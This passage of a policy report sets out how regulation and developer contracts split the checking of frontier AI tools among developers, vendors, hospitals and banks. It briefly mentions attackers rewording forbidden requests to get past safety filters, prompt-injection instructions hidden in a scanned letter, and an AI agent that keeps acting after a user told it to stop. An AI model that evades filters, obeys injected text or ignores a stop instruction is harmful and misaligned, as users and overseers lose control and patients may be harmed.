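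Examiners also cannot enforce the new text as a standard. The OCC states that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance *alone* will not. The difference is small, because a footnote in the full guidance preserves the agencies' power to act against breaches of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model management.

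The guidance also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. If a bank buys a statistical credit score and a tool built on a frontier model that summarises loan applications for its staff, the guidance covers the score but not the summaries, even though a loan officer may read the summary more closely.

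The exclusion is partly defensible, because guidance written for conventional models could become a formality when applied to frontier models. A validator can examine the formula and development data of a credit score but would have little to examine in a frontier model except its outputs. But the exclusion leaves banks with the least specific guidance on the models they know least about. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, raised this problem in a May speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), asking how expectations about third parties should apply to AI tools from vendors and which parts of model risk management should apply to AI.

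In April the agencies promised to ask the public such questions "in the near future" through a formal request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. In May another law firm's note, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), still described the request as a plan. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

#### What still applies to generative AI in a bank

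The guidance excludes generative AI, but the agencies still expect a bank to use its ordinary risk management and governance to decide on controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Consumer law also applies, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant its specific reasons, whatever software it used. A bank therefore needs to know enough about its AI to explain what the AI contributed to the decision.

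The agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers also applies, but they have proposed replacing it. Both versions are non-binding. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the replacement proposed on 11 September is less detailed and gives banks more room to tailor their checks. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and they will withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finish the new one.

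Examiners' questions may matter more in practice. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were asking banks whether their AI vendors, and the vendors' subcontractors, meet standards comparable to the banks' own. They also asked which staff could step in when a system failed, and how the bank would leave a vendor whose system had been compromised. The question about subcontractors can cover the frontier developer behind a vendor's product, which the model risk guidance never covers for generative AI, but the bank still has to get the answer from companies that may decline to give it.

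The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, sets out sixteen components for federal examiners to consider, including vendor risk, testing, monitoring and independent challenge. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, following an executive order this autumn, and does not imply that the models are especially able. The document bases the strength of controls more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, examiners would apply fairly light scrutiny to the loan-summary tool until staff began to rely on its summaries to refuse applicants.

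Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It also reports that the OCC suggests a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks where it relies on outside or continuously updated models. This could mean checking more often, because the model keeps changing, or checking less, because the bank can see so little of it, and the OCC leaves that choice to judgement.

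State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. US banks therefore face many questions about AI from several sources, but have no binding rule on what they must check. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* still lists as an open question what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, has an outage or becomes hard to replace. The question is fair, though the association represents banks and has an interest in sharing responsibility with suppliers.

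### Regulators that examine the supplier

A bank has limited means to hold a very large technology supplier to account, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets regulators oversee critical suppliers directly. Financial firms remain fully responsible for their use of technology suppliers. The EU's financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical and appoint one of themselves to oversee it. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months.

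The overseer can make recommendations to a supplier but cannot order a repair. If the supplier rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The supplier therefore risks losing its bank customers all at once, which no single bank could bring about. In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers. They included the large cloud companies and some data and consulting firms, but no company whose main business is training frontier models. Google and Microsoft develop models and also sell cloud services, so some oversight may reach models indirectly.

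The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, so these duties did not yet apply to any company. That month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

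The Bank Service Company Act lets US agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and they use it to examine the firms that run banks' core systems. It is less clear that this power extends to a developer whose model reaches the bank through a vendor and a cloud host.

Direct supervision addresses one of the difficulties in Holmström's analysis of teams, because an outside body can examine the supplier's conduct and penalise it separately. DORA and the UK regime, though, chiefly cover outages, cyberattacks and dependence on a few companies. An overseer might find that a cloud host has no proper backup site, but would probably not check whether a model summarises loan applications accurately. Both regimes are also meant to protect the financial system. A hospital that uses the same model on the same servers gets some indirect benefit from a more reliable supplier, but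 has no right to see the overseer's findings.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers all three parties in the discharge example. The hospital is a "deployer". The vendor is the "provider" of an AI system, because it puts the product on the market under its own name. The developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and has separate duties.

The main duties of the hospital and the vendor apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, and uses listed in an annex, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A drafting tool that is not a medical device is probably not high-risk. If the vendor's tool also recommended doses and counted as a medical device that needs an independent assessment, the duties would apply.

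Article 13 would then require the vendor to give the hospital instructions covering the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and the human oversight it needs. Under Article 26 the hospital has to follow those instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and monitor the system in use. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it has to tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must report a serious incident to the vendor immediately, and then to the authorities. Few other regimes so clearly require the institution to send information back to the vendor. If eleven hospitals each reported serious mix-ups between two similarly named drugs, the vendor would have to connect the reports. Ordinary errors that a doctor caught in time might never meet the threshold for a serious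 incident.

Under Article 25, an institution takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital would meet the last condition if its staff began using a general drafting tool to decide which emergency patients to see first. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid this duty with a well-drafted restriction, even if the hospital needs the information just as much.

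Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private ones, including lenders that use credit-scoring AI, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the authorities of the result. The duty covers most of the uses in the annex but not medical devices as such. In similar cases the institution may rely on an assessment the provider has already done. This spares a small public body work that it might do badly, but an institution that copies the provider's assessment adds no second check.

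Unlike the English standards and US bank guidance, Article 53 places duties on the developer. The developer must give companies that build its model into their own systems enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the documentation on what the model can and cannot do goes to the vendor, not the hospital. If the vendor's product is not high-risk, nothing in Article 13 or 53 requires the vendor to pass on what it has learned.

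Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for most uses in the annex, and national authorities can investigate later. An independent body assesses AI in many medical devices. When a provider assesses its own system, the deploying institution's checks are the only outside review before someone uses the product on a patient or a borrower.

The duties also start at different times. Those on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties for uses in the annex from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An institution has to check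 whether its duties follow the original dates or the postponed ones. On either schedule, the developer's duties to the vendor start well before the vendor's duties to a hospital.

### US government agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They assign most of the oversight work to the agency using the AI. Both would apply to a discharge tool in a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the hospital is part of a federal agency.

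Under M-25-21, an agency has to identify "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people affected a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system has to review the impact assessment. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency has to stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. A draft that a doctor corrects and signs may not count as a principal basis for a decision, in which case the veterans' hospital would not have to apply these requirements to the tool.

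OMB expected that agencies would often lack access to a model's code or training data, and told them to test in other ways, such as sending the system questions and examining the answers. This form of local validation can't reveal a failure that the developer found and kept to itself.

M-25-22 directs agencies to get the missing information through contracts. For purchases that began on or after 1 October 2025, it directs them to seek terms that let them monitor performance, meet the requirements for high-impact uses and learn of new AI features before the supplier adds them. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, directs agencies that buy language models to obtain the supplier's usage policy and a model or system card. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has also drafted a contract clause for AI suppliers. The memoranda still place these duties on the agency,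 and a supplier owes information only if it signs a contract that requires it.

OMB sees agencies' waivers and lists of AI uses, and inspectors general or congressional auditors can investigate. No outside body routinely repeats an agency's tests. The table compares these duties with those in the other regimes. "No one" means that the rules assign the duty to nobody, though a contract may assign some of these duties.

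| Regime | Who on the supply side must check | Who on the institution's side must check | Who must tell whom | Who outside verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Vendor, with one reusable safety case | Hospital, with a new safety case for each deployment | Vendor tells hospital | No one |
| Joint Commission certification (voluntary) | No one | Hospital, through its own procedures | No one | Joint Commission, for the organisation but not the tool |
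| US health-record rule, HTI-1 | Vendor, for predictive tools it supplies | No one | Vendor tells hospital | Certification bodies, for the record system but not the tool's accuracy |
| FDA, exempt decision support | No one | No one; the doctor must be able to review the basis | Software maker shows the doctor the basis | No one before sale |
| US bank guidance, traditional models (non-binding) | No one | Bank | No one | Bank examiners |
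| US banks, generative AI | No one specifically | Bank, under general risk management | No one specifically | Bank examiners, without a specific standard |
| EU DORA | Critical supplier, for resilience | Bank | Supplier tells overseer on request | EU overseer, for designated suppliers |
| UK critical third parties | Designated supplier, for resilience | Bank | Supplier tells regulators and affected firms | UK regulators, once the Treasury designates a supplier |
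| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor | Hospital or bank | Each tells the other; both report to authorities | Independent bodies for some products; national authorities afterwards |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer, for the most capable models | No one | Developer tells vendor and AI Office; no one has to tell the hospital | AI Office |
| US agencies, OMB memoranda | No one, except by contract | Agency, for high-impact uses | Supplier tells agency, by contract | No one routinely |

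## What contracts and access terms let each side see and change

Where the law doesn't assign a check to anyone, contracts determine who can see a deployed model and who can change it. The discharge-summary tool depends on at least two contracts, one between the vendor and the developer or a cloud host, and one between the hospital and the vendor. Developers publish their standard terms, so anyone can read what a customer gets without negotiating, though large customers often negotiate better terms. Published terms are good evidence of what a company has promised and reserved the right to do, but weaker evidence of what its staff do from day to day.

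### One patient's notes under three arrangements

Suppose a doctor requests a draft discharge summary for a woman leaving the hospital. The vendor's software gathers the woman's notes, adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model as a *prompt*. The model's draft leaves out her blood thinner. What happens to the text next depends on an account setting that neither the doctor nor the patient sees.

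A developer that runs the model on its own service ordinarily keeps a copy of prompts and outputs for a limited time. Anthropic calls its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, "Covered Models". Under the policy in its *Covered Models*, it keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically. Safety classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, screen requests as they arrive, and other automated systems review the stored text. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the text by default. If the systems flag it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse.

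These checks look for misuse, so the doctor who signs the draft has the first chance to notice the missing blood thinner, then the family doctor, then the patient. If the mistake is found five weeks later, Anthropic will normally have deleted the prompt, and investigators will depend on the vendor's logs.

Under *zero data retention*, the developer agrees not to store the text after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results, however, and may keep text that its systems flag. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks on such accounts examine each interaction separately. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. If the hospital discovers the missing drug the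 next morning, the developer has no copy to examine, and the hospital has to find a lawful way to send the notes again.

Anthropic does not normally offer zero retention on Covered Models. It has made a temporary exception, which it can withdraw, for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A tool that a vendor sells to forty hospitals is not an internal application, so the vendor would need separate terms with Anthropic to extend the exception to those hospitals.

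In the cloud arrangement, which company handles the data depends on which of several similarly named products the vendor bought. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood on 4 December, the cloud company is the data processor (the firm that handles personal data on a customer's behalf) for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the version that Google manages on Google Cloud. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, the version it manages on Google Cloud, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. A hospital that knows only that its tool "runs on Amazon" therefore doesn't know which company is handling its patients' notes. The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies on every cloud, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed version the stored text stays with the cloud provider.

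| | Developer's service, ordinary retention | Developer's service, zero retention | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Developer, usually for 30 days | No one at the developer, with exceptions for flagged text | Amazon, for 30 days with a Covered Model |
| Who runs misuse checks | Developer, on single requests and patterns | Developer, mostly on single requests | Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply; Amazon's terms govern its own checks |
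| Who can read a flagged case | Approved reviewers at the developer | Usually no one at OpenAI; Anthropic may keep flagged text | Depends on Amazon's terms |
| Who learns of a missing medicine | Hospital, and others only if it tells them | The same | The same, with one more company to tell |

The choice also affects how the vendor can build its product. Anthropic's service for US patient data doesn't cover batch processing, so a vendor that wanted to prepare the next day's summaries in an overnight batch would have to redesign the tool. Anthropic's servers reject most, but not all, requests that use a feature outside the agreement, and the company warns that a successful request doesn't prove the agreement covers the feature.

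### What confidentiality costs

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want the text deleted, because thieves can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

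US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not seem to require deletion, though. Anthropic tells organisations with patient data to use its "HIPAA-ready" service, which protects stored text with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and says they do not also need zero retention. A US hospital that insists on zero retention is probably asking for more than the law requires. OpenAI, however, will store text in its UK region only for customers who have zero retention or a similar setting that keeps their content out of its abuse logs. An NHS hospital that wants its text stored in Britain therefore has to accept that OpenAI will keep little record of it.

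Developers want to keep the text because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Someone who has stolen the vendor's access key might also send requests that each look ordinary. OpenAI is also concerned about the model's conduct, such as an agent that keeps acting after a user has told it to stop.

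Zero retention probably makes only a limited difference to whether the developer notices clinical errors, because the developer wasn't looking for them. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI also promised to use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and not to use it to improve its products unless the customer agreed. It could therefore hold a thousand drafts that omit the same drug and have no clear permission to learn from them. Zero retention matters more after someone complains. If eleven hospitals report that the tool mixes up two drugs, stored prompts would let the developer's engineers, with the customer's consent, see exactly what the model received.

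Retention can also reduce outside scrutiny. Anthropic introduced its retention rule to improve its own oversight, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions.

Both companies have since designed a compromise in which the developer's software searches for patterns in text that the customer stores or holds the keys to. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which alerts go straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that a company's systems may still be able to access data that its employees can't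 see. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Customers in regulated industries asked for this because they wanted their own trained staff to read any flagged material. Those staff know the context better, so a hospital pharmacist can tell a poisoning case from a person planning one more easily than a reviewer at Anthropic can. But the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts, as the security news site Help Net Security notes. In the discharge example the customer is the vendor, which may have a dozen employees and no pharmacist, and the hospital sees the alert only if its own contract requires the vendor to pass it on. An organisation may also have to investigate misuse by its own staff.

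None of these promises is permanent. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. Once it has done so, its staff may read flagged text if OpenAI thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. A board that approved the tool because nobody at the developer could read patients' notes needs to know whether the vendor would forward that notice.

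### What the hospital cannot see

The hospital cannot see most of what it would like to know about the model. Developers do not publish lists of the documents they trained a model on, so a board that tests the tool on well-known teaching cases can't rule out that the model has already learned the answers. The hospital's own past admissions are safer test cases because the model is less likely to have seen them. Developers also choose which test results to release. They say little about what triggers their safeguards, and the DeepLearning.AI article found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria for "unsafe" use. They can change the filters, the background instructions or the software that runs the model without changing its name. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, so a doctor who wants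 to know why the blood thinner disappeared may not see the step where it was dropped.

The system card fills some of these gaps. The table compares Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which is still on sale, with questions a hospital board has to answer.

| The board's question | What the card offers | Who could answer the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model invent findings? | Less often than earlier models in Anthropic's tests | Hospital, by comparing drafts with records |
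| How often does a draft omit a medicine? | No direct evidence | Vendor and hospital, by testing the finished tool |
| Does it write as well in Polish as in English? | One sentence saying that quality varies by language | Hospital, with bilingual staff |
| Could hidden instructions in a scanned letter mislead it? | Test results on prompt injection | Vendor, which decides what text the model receives |
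| Will a filter block the summary of a poisoning? | A description of the filters on biology and cybersecurity | Hospital, by trying past cases; Anthropic, if it shared its rate of false alarms |
| Might a draft state something false because the vendor's template asks for it? | A warning that this model complies more often than other recent Claude models when it judges the harm to be low | Vendor, by showing the hospital its instructions |
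| Which model will we be using in March? | Results for one release only | Vendor, by contract |

The card doesn't answer any of these questions, though Anthropic can't reasonably be expected to know how good a Polish discharge summary will be in Leeds. The card is most useful as a list of things to test. For example, a board that read the line about system prompts would know to ask for the vendor's template.

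### When the model changes

The question about March is partly up to the vendor. *Version pinning* means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a general name that the developer may later point to a newer version. OpenAI's documentation lists many models by name and date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", but lists several recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, without a date. A vendor using one of those has to find out whether the undated name will always refer to the same model.

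Pinning keeps the hospital's validation relevant for longer, since a new version can be worse at a particular task even if it is better overall. But pinning keeps only the model constant. When Anthropic reduced its biology blocks in August, a vendor that had pinned Fable 5 could still have seen the tool behave differently on a case of food poisoning. A pin also lasts only until the developer retires the version, and an old version may lack later safety fixes.

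The contracts give hospitals little warning of changes that could affect patient care. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI notifies customers if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. ConductAtlas quotes the same deadline from the version dated 1 January 2026. These terms seem unlikely to help a hospital, because OpenAI might not count a small rise in omitted medicines as reduced functionality, or know about it, and a review board that meets once a month might not meet before the deadline.

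OpenAI gives customers much better terms when it changes the subcontractors that handle personal data than when it changes a model. In its data processing addendum, in force since January, OpenAI promises to announce each new subcontractor and allows 30 days for objections. If the two sides can't resolve an objection, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds what the customer has prepaid for the remaining period. Privacy law explains most of the difference, because European rules require that customers have a say over subcontractors, and no comparable rule covers new models.

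Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end the whole agreement with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access without advance notice if, for example, it believes that the law prohibits the service or that someone is attacking the service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A hospital board that repeated its full local validation on a replacement would struggle to finish within 30 days.

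### Audits and warnings

Customers' inspection rights cover security and privacy much better than accuracy. OpenAI's customers can request an independent auditor's report on its security controls once a year. Where privacy law requires it, they can also audit how OpenAI handles personal data, at their own expense and at most once a year. OpenAI may offer a summary of existing reports instead where the law allows. Anthropic also provides independent reports on its security. These reports are useful, but a company could pass every security check even if its model left out one blood thinner in fifty.

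On paper, Anthropic can find out more about a vendor's tool than the vendor can about Anthropic's model. Its main commercial terms give customers no right to audit the model's performance, but require them to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. An older copy of the terms for Anthropic's models on Bedrock contained the same duty, so buying through Bedrock did not remove it at that time.

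The duty to warn has the same limits. OpenAI must tell customers "without undue delay" about a personal data breach, which it defines as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of their data. An update that made the model confuse milligrams with micrograms would not be a breach under this definition. If OpenAI's engineers discovered the error, the company might well warn customers to protect its reputation, but the addendum does not oblige it to. Anthropic emails customers when it changes its commercial terms or usage policy. The email goes to the vendor, so the hospital depends on the vendor to read it and work out what it means for patients.

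### Who pays for a mistake

Both developers leave the quality of outputs to the customer, and neither warrants that outputs will be accurate. Anthropic sells its service "as is" and makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. The vendor must also warn the hospital not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. OpenAI does warrant that its service will broadly match its documentation.

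OpenAI goes further on medicine. In its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, the company says it does not intend customers to diagnose or treat illness with its services. A clause on ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, requires clinicians to use independent judgement and bars them from relying "primarily or solely" on the output or using the product to analyse medical images. These terms closely follow the conditions under which US law exempts decision-support software from review as a medical device. OpenAI has in effect made the hospital responsible for keeping the product within the exemption.

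If something goes wrong, both companies cap what they owe the customer at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and largely exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from its cap. The caps can be very low because generating text costs little. Suppose the vendor pays Anthropic 5p a draft, and forty hospitals each discharge 30,000 patients a year. That comes to 1.2 million drafts and £60,000 in fees, so the vendor could recover at most £60,000 for an error that affected all forty hospitals. A single patient left disabled by a wrong dose could be owed many times that amount.

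The developers do offer an *indemnity*, a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer, but for the model's output it covers only intellectual property claims. If a publisher claims that a discharge summary infringes its copyright, the developer will defend the vendor, with exceptions that include output the vendor has combined with other companies' products. The developer won't defend the vendor if a patient claims that the summary seriously harmed her, which is a far more likely claim in a hospital.

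The indemnity that customers give is wider. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customer has to cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's application, and the cap does not apply. If the patient sued OpenAI over the missing blood thinner, the vendor might have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic asks customers to cover claims about the data they send or about use that breaks its usage policy, also without a cap.

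Developers have a case for limiting their liability, since a company that earns 5p from a summary can't insure the patient's life and doesn't control whether the doctor reads the draft. If developers had to bear the full loss, they would charge much more or refuse to serve hospitals. Low caps and "as is" clauses are also ordinary in business software. But the economic theory of shared effort suggests that a party takes less care when it bears little of the loss, and £60,000 is too small to influence a developer of this size. Reputation and the fear of regulation probably give it more reason to test. The patient has signed neither contract, so the caps don't bind her and she can try to sue the developer directly. She would have to prove that the model was at fault, rather than the vendor's selection of notes or the doctor who signed.

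### The vendor in the middle

The vendor probably accepted Anthropic's terms without signing anything. The terms take effect when a customer clicks to accept them or first uses the service, whichever comes sooner, so an engineer who tries out an access key may have bound the company, provided that the engineer had the authority to. Anthropic can change the terms by posting new ones 30 days before they take effect, or immediately if the law has changed.

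The hospital's contract with the vendor may run for three years and take its lawyers months to negotiate. They might ask for 90 days' notice of any change of model, a right to inspect test results and £5 million of cover for harm to patients. A small vendor that needs the sale may agree to all three. But it can honour the notice period only as long as the developer keeps the old version running. It can show its own test results but not the developer's. It can also recover almost none of the £5 million from the developer, so the first claim could bankrupt the vendor. A careful board would ask to see what the developer has promised the vendor.

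The vendor can protect itself by buying insurance, keeping its own logs for longer than 30 days, or having a second developer's model ready, though the hospital would need to validate that model too. The vendor has little chance of changing the developer's terms, and a dispute over them goes to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for British and European customers or San Francisco for most others. Arbitration is usually private, so other hospitals might never hear about the fault that caused the dispute.

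Large customers have more bargaining power. Anthropic developed its compromise on data storage with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The US Department of War demanded that the company drop limits on use altogether. A vendor selling to forty hospitals accepts the standard terms, even though its tool may affect more patients than most of those large customers' projects do.

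### Why developers hold information back

Developers give three main reasons for saying less than hospitals want. The most persuasive is security, because an attacker who knew exactly what a filter blocks could word a request to get past it in far fewer than hundreds of attempts. The second is commercial secrecy. Rivals could copy a training method or train their own models on another model's full reasoning, and both companies' terms forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use its output to build competing models. Developers also worry that published tests lose their value, because anyone can then prepare a model for them. Independent testers share this concern. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, kept its questions from Anthropic to protect them.

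Hospitals and banks can reply that they mostly don't need the secret parts. A hospital needs to know how often a biology filter blocks ordinary clinical notes and when the filter last changed, not the rules that trigger it. A regulated firm is also accountable for the systems it uses, even those it didn't build. Anthropic reports that customers questioned whether its automated monitoring would meet their regulatory standards, and they could hardly judge that without knowing how the monitoring works.

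Both developers can already share sensitive information under the confidentiality clauses in their contracts, and OpenAI sends out its security audit reports under such a clause. But anyone can become a customer with a click, including a competitor or an attacker, so a developer can't safely send every customer what it might tell a hospital. It can check who is asking first, as Anthropic already does before it gives an organisation access to Mythos.

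## What surveys, compliance audits and interviews show

Laws and contracts leave most of the testing on real patients and customers to the deploying institution. Surveys show how many institutions report doing this testing, and NHS records show how often the paperwork for it exists. Nearly all of this evidence concerns older predictive tools, such as sepsis risk scores, or hospital software in general. Applying it to frontier models assumes that hospitals check a drafting tool built on one about as carefully as a risk score, and some probably check it less carefully.

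### How many American hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association (AHA) regularly surveys US hospitals about their computer systems. In a September 2025 brief, ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health IT, analysed the answers from 2023 and 2024. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to the electronic record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among those hospitals, 80% had tools from their health-record vendor, 52% had tools from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded, and the office weighted the results to adjust for some kinds of hospital being less likely to respond.

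Most users reported at least some testing on local data. In 2024, 82% had evaluated some or all of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated only some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
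| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated only some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored only some or few after launch | Not asked | 20% |

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published lower figures in January 2025. They found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). They used the 2023 round of the same survey, for which ASTP/ONC gives 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

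The two analyses almost certainly agree. If hospitals that evaluated only some or few of their models are not counted as evaluating them, ASTP/ONC's 2023 figures drop to 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The bias figure is the same as Nong's, and the accuracy figure is within two points of hers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also describes Nong's earlier result as the share of hospitals that evaluate "consistently". Fewer than half of these hospitals tested most of their models for bias in 2023, but nearly three-quarters tested at least a few.

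In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias. That leaves at most about 3% who reported testing none for accuracy and 5% who reported testing none for bias. The AHA asks hospitals to give the survey to whoever knows most about their health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested the tools, a local review board probably wouldn't either, even if somebody did.

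The question's wording also makes the results look somewhat better than they are. It covers evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed hospital in a large chain could truthfully answer yes if head office had tested the model on patients in the chain's city hospitals. That test is useful and independent of the vendor, but it isn't *local validation* for the small hospital. The survey also doesn't measure how good the tests were, so a comparison of fifty predictions with patients' outcomes counts as much as a year-long study.

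Hospitals also reported who was accountable for evaluating models. Sixty-six percent had a committee specifically for predictive AI, 60% named department heads and 55% named a senior executive. Most (74%) named more than one of the five options, and 13% named all five. ASTP/ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each form a "line of defence". That comparison may be generous, because each line in a bank has a different job, and the survey doesn't show whether this is true of those accountable in a hospital. If it isn't, Cheng's result about people checking for errors applies inside the hospital too, and each may do less because of the others.

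All five options were parts of the hospital or its health system, so the survey can't show how many hospitals skipped a test because they thought the vendor had done it. That number would be the most direct evidence of an oversight gap.

### Which hospitals do the testing

Testing is much more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system. The table gives ASTP/ONC's 2024 figures for hospitals that evaluated or monitored all or most of their predictive models. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is at least 35 miles from any other hospital.

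| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals widened between 2023 and 2024. The share that evaluated most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The fall may be noise, but the national improvement came from the hospitals that were already ahead. Independent hospitals are also less exposed, because only 37% of them used predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members.

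Hospitals were also more likely to test a tool locally if they had built it themselves than if they had bought it through their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, a news report on Nong's study. This is a problem for the idea of two layers, because only the hospitals that buy their tools could have both, and they test less. A hospital that builds its own model is both developer and deploying institution, so it has one layer however much it tests.

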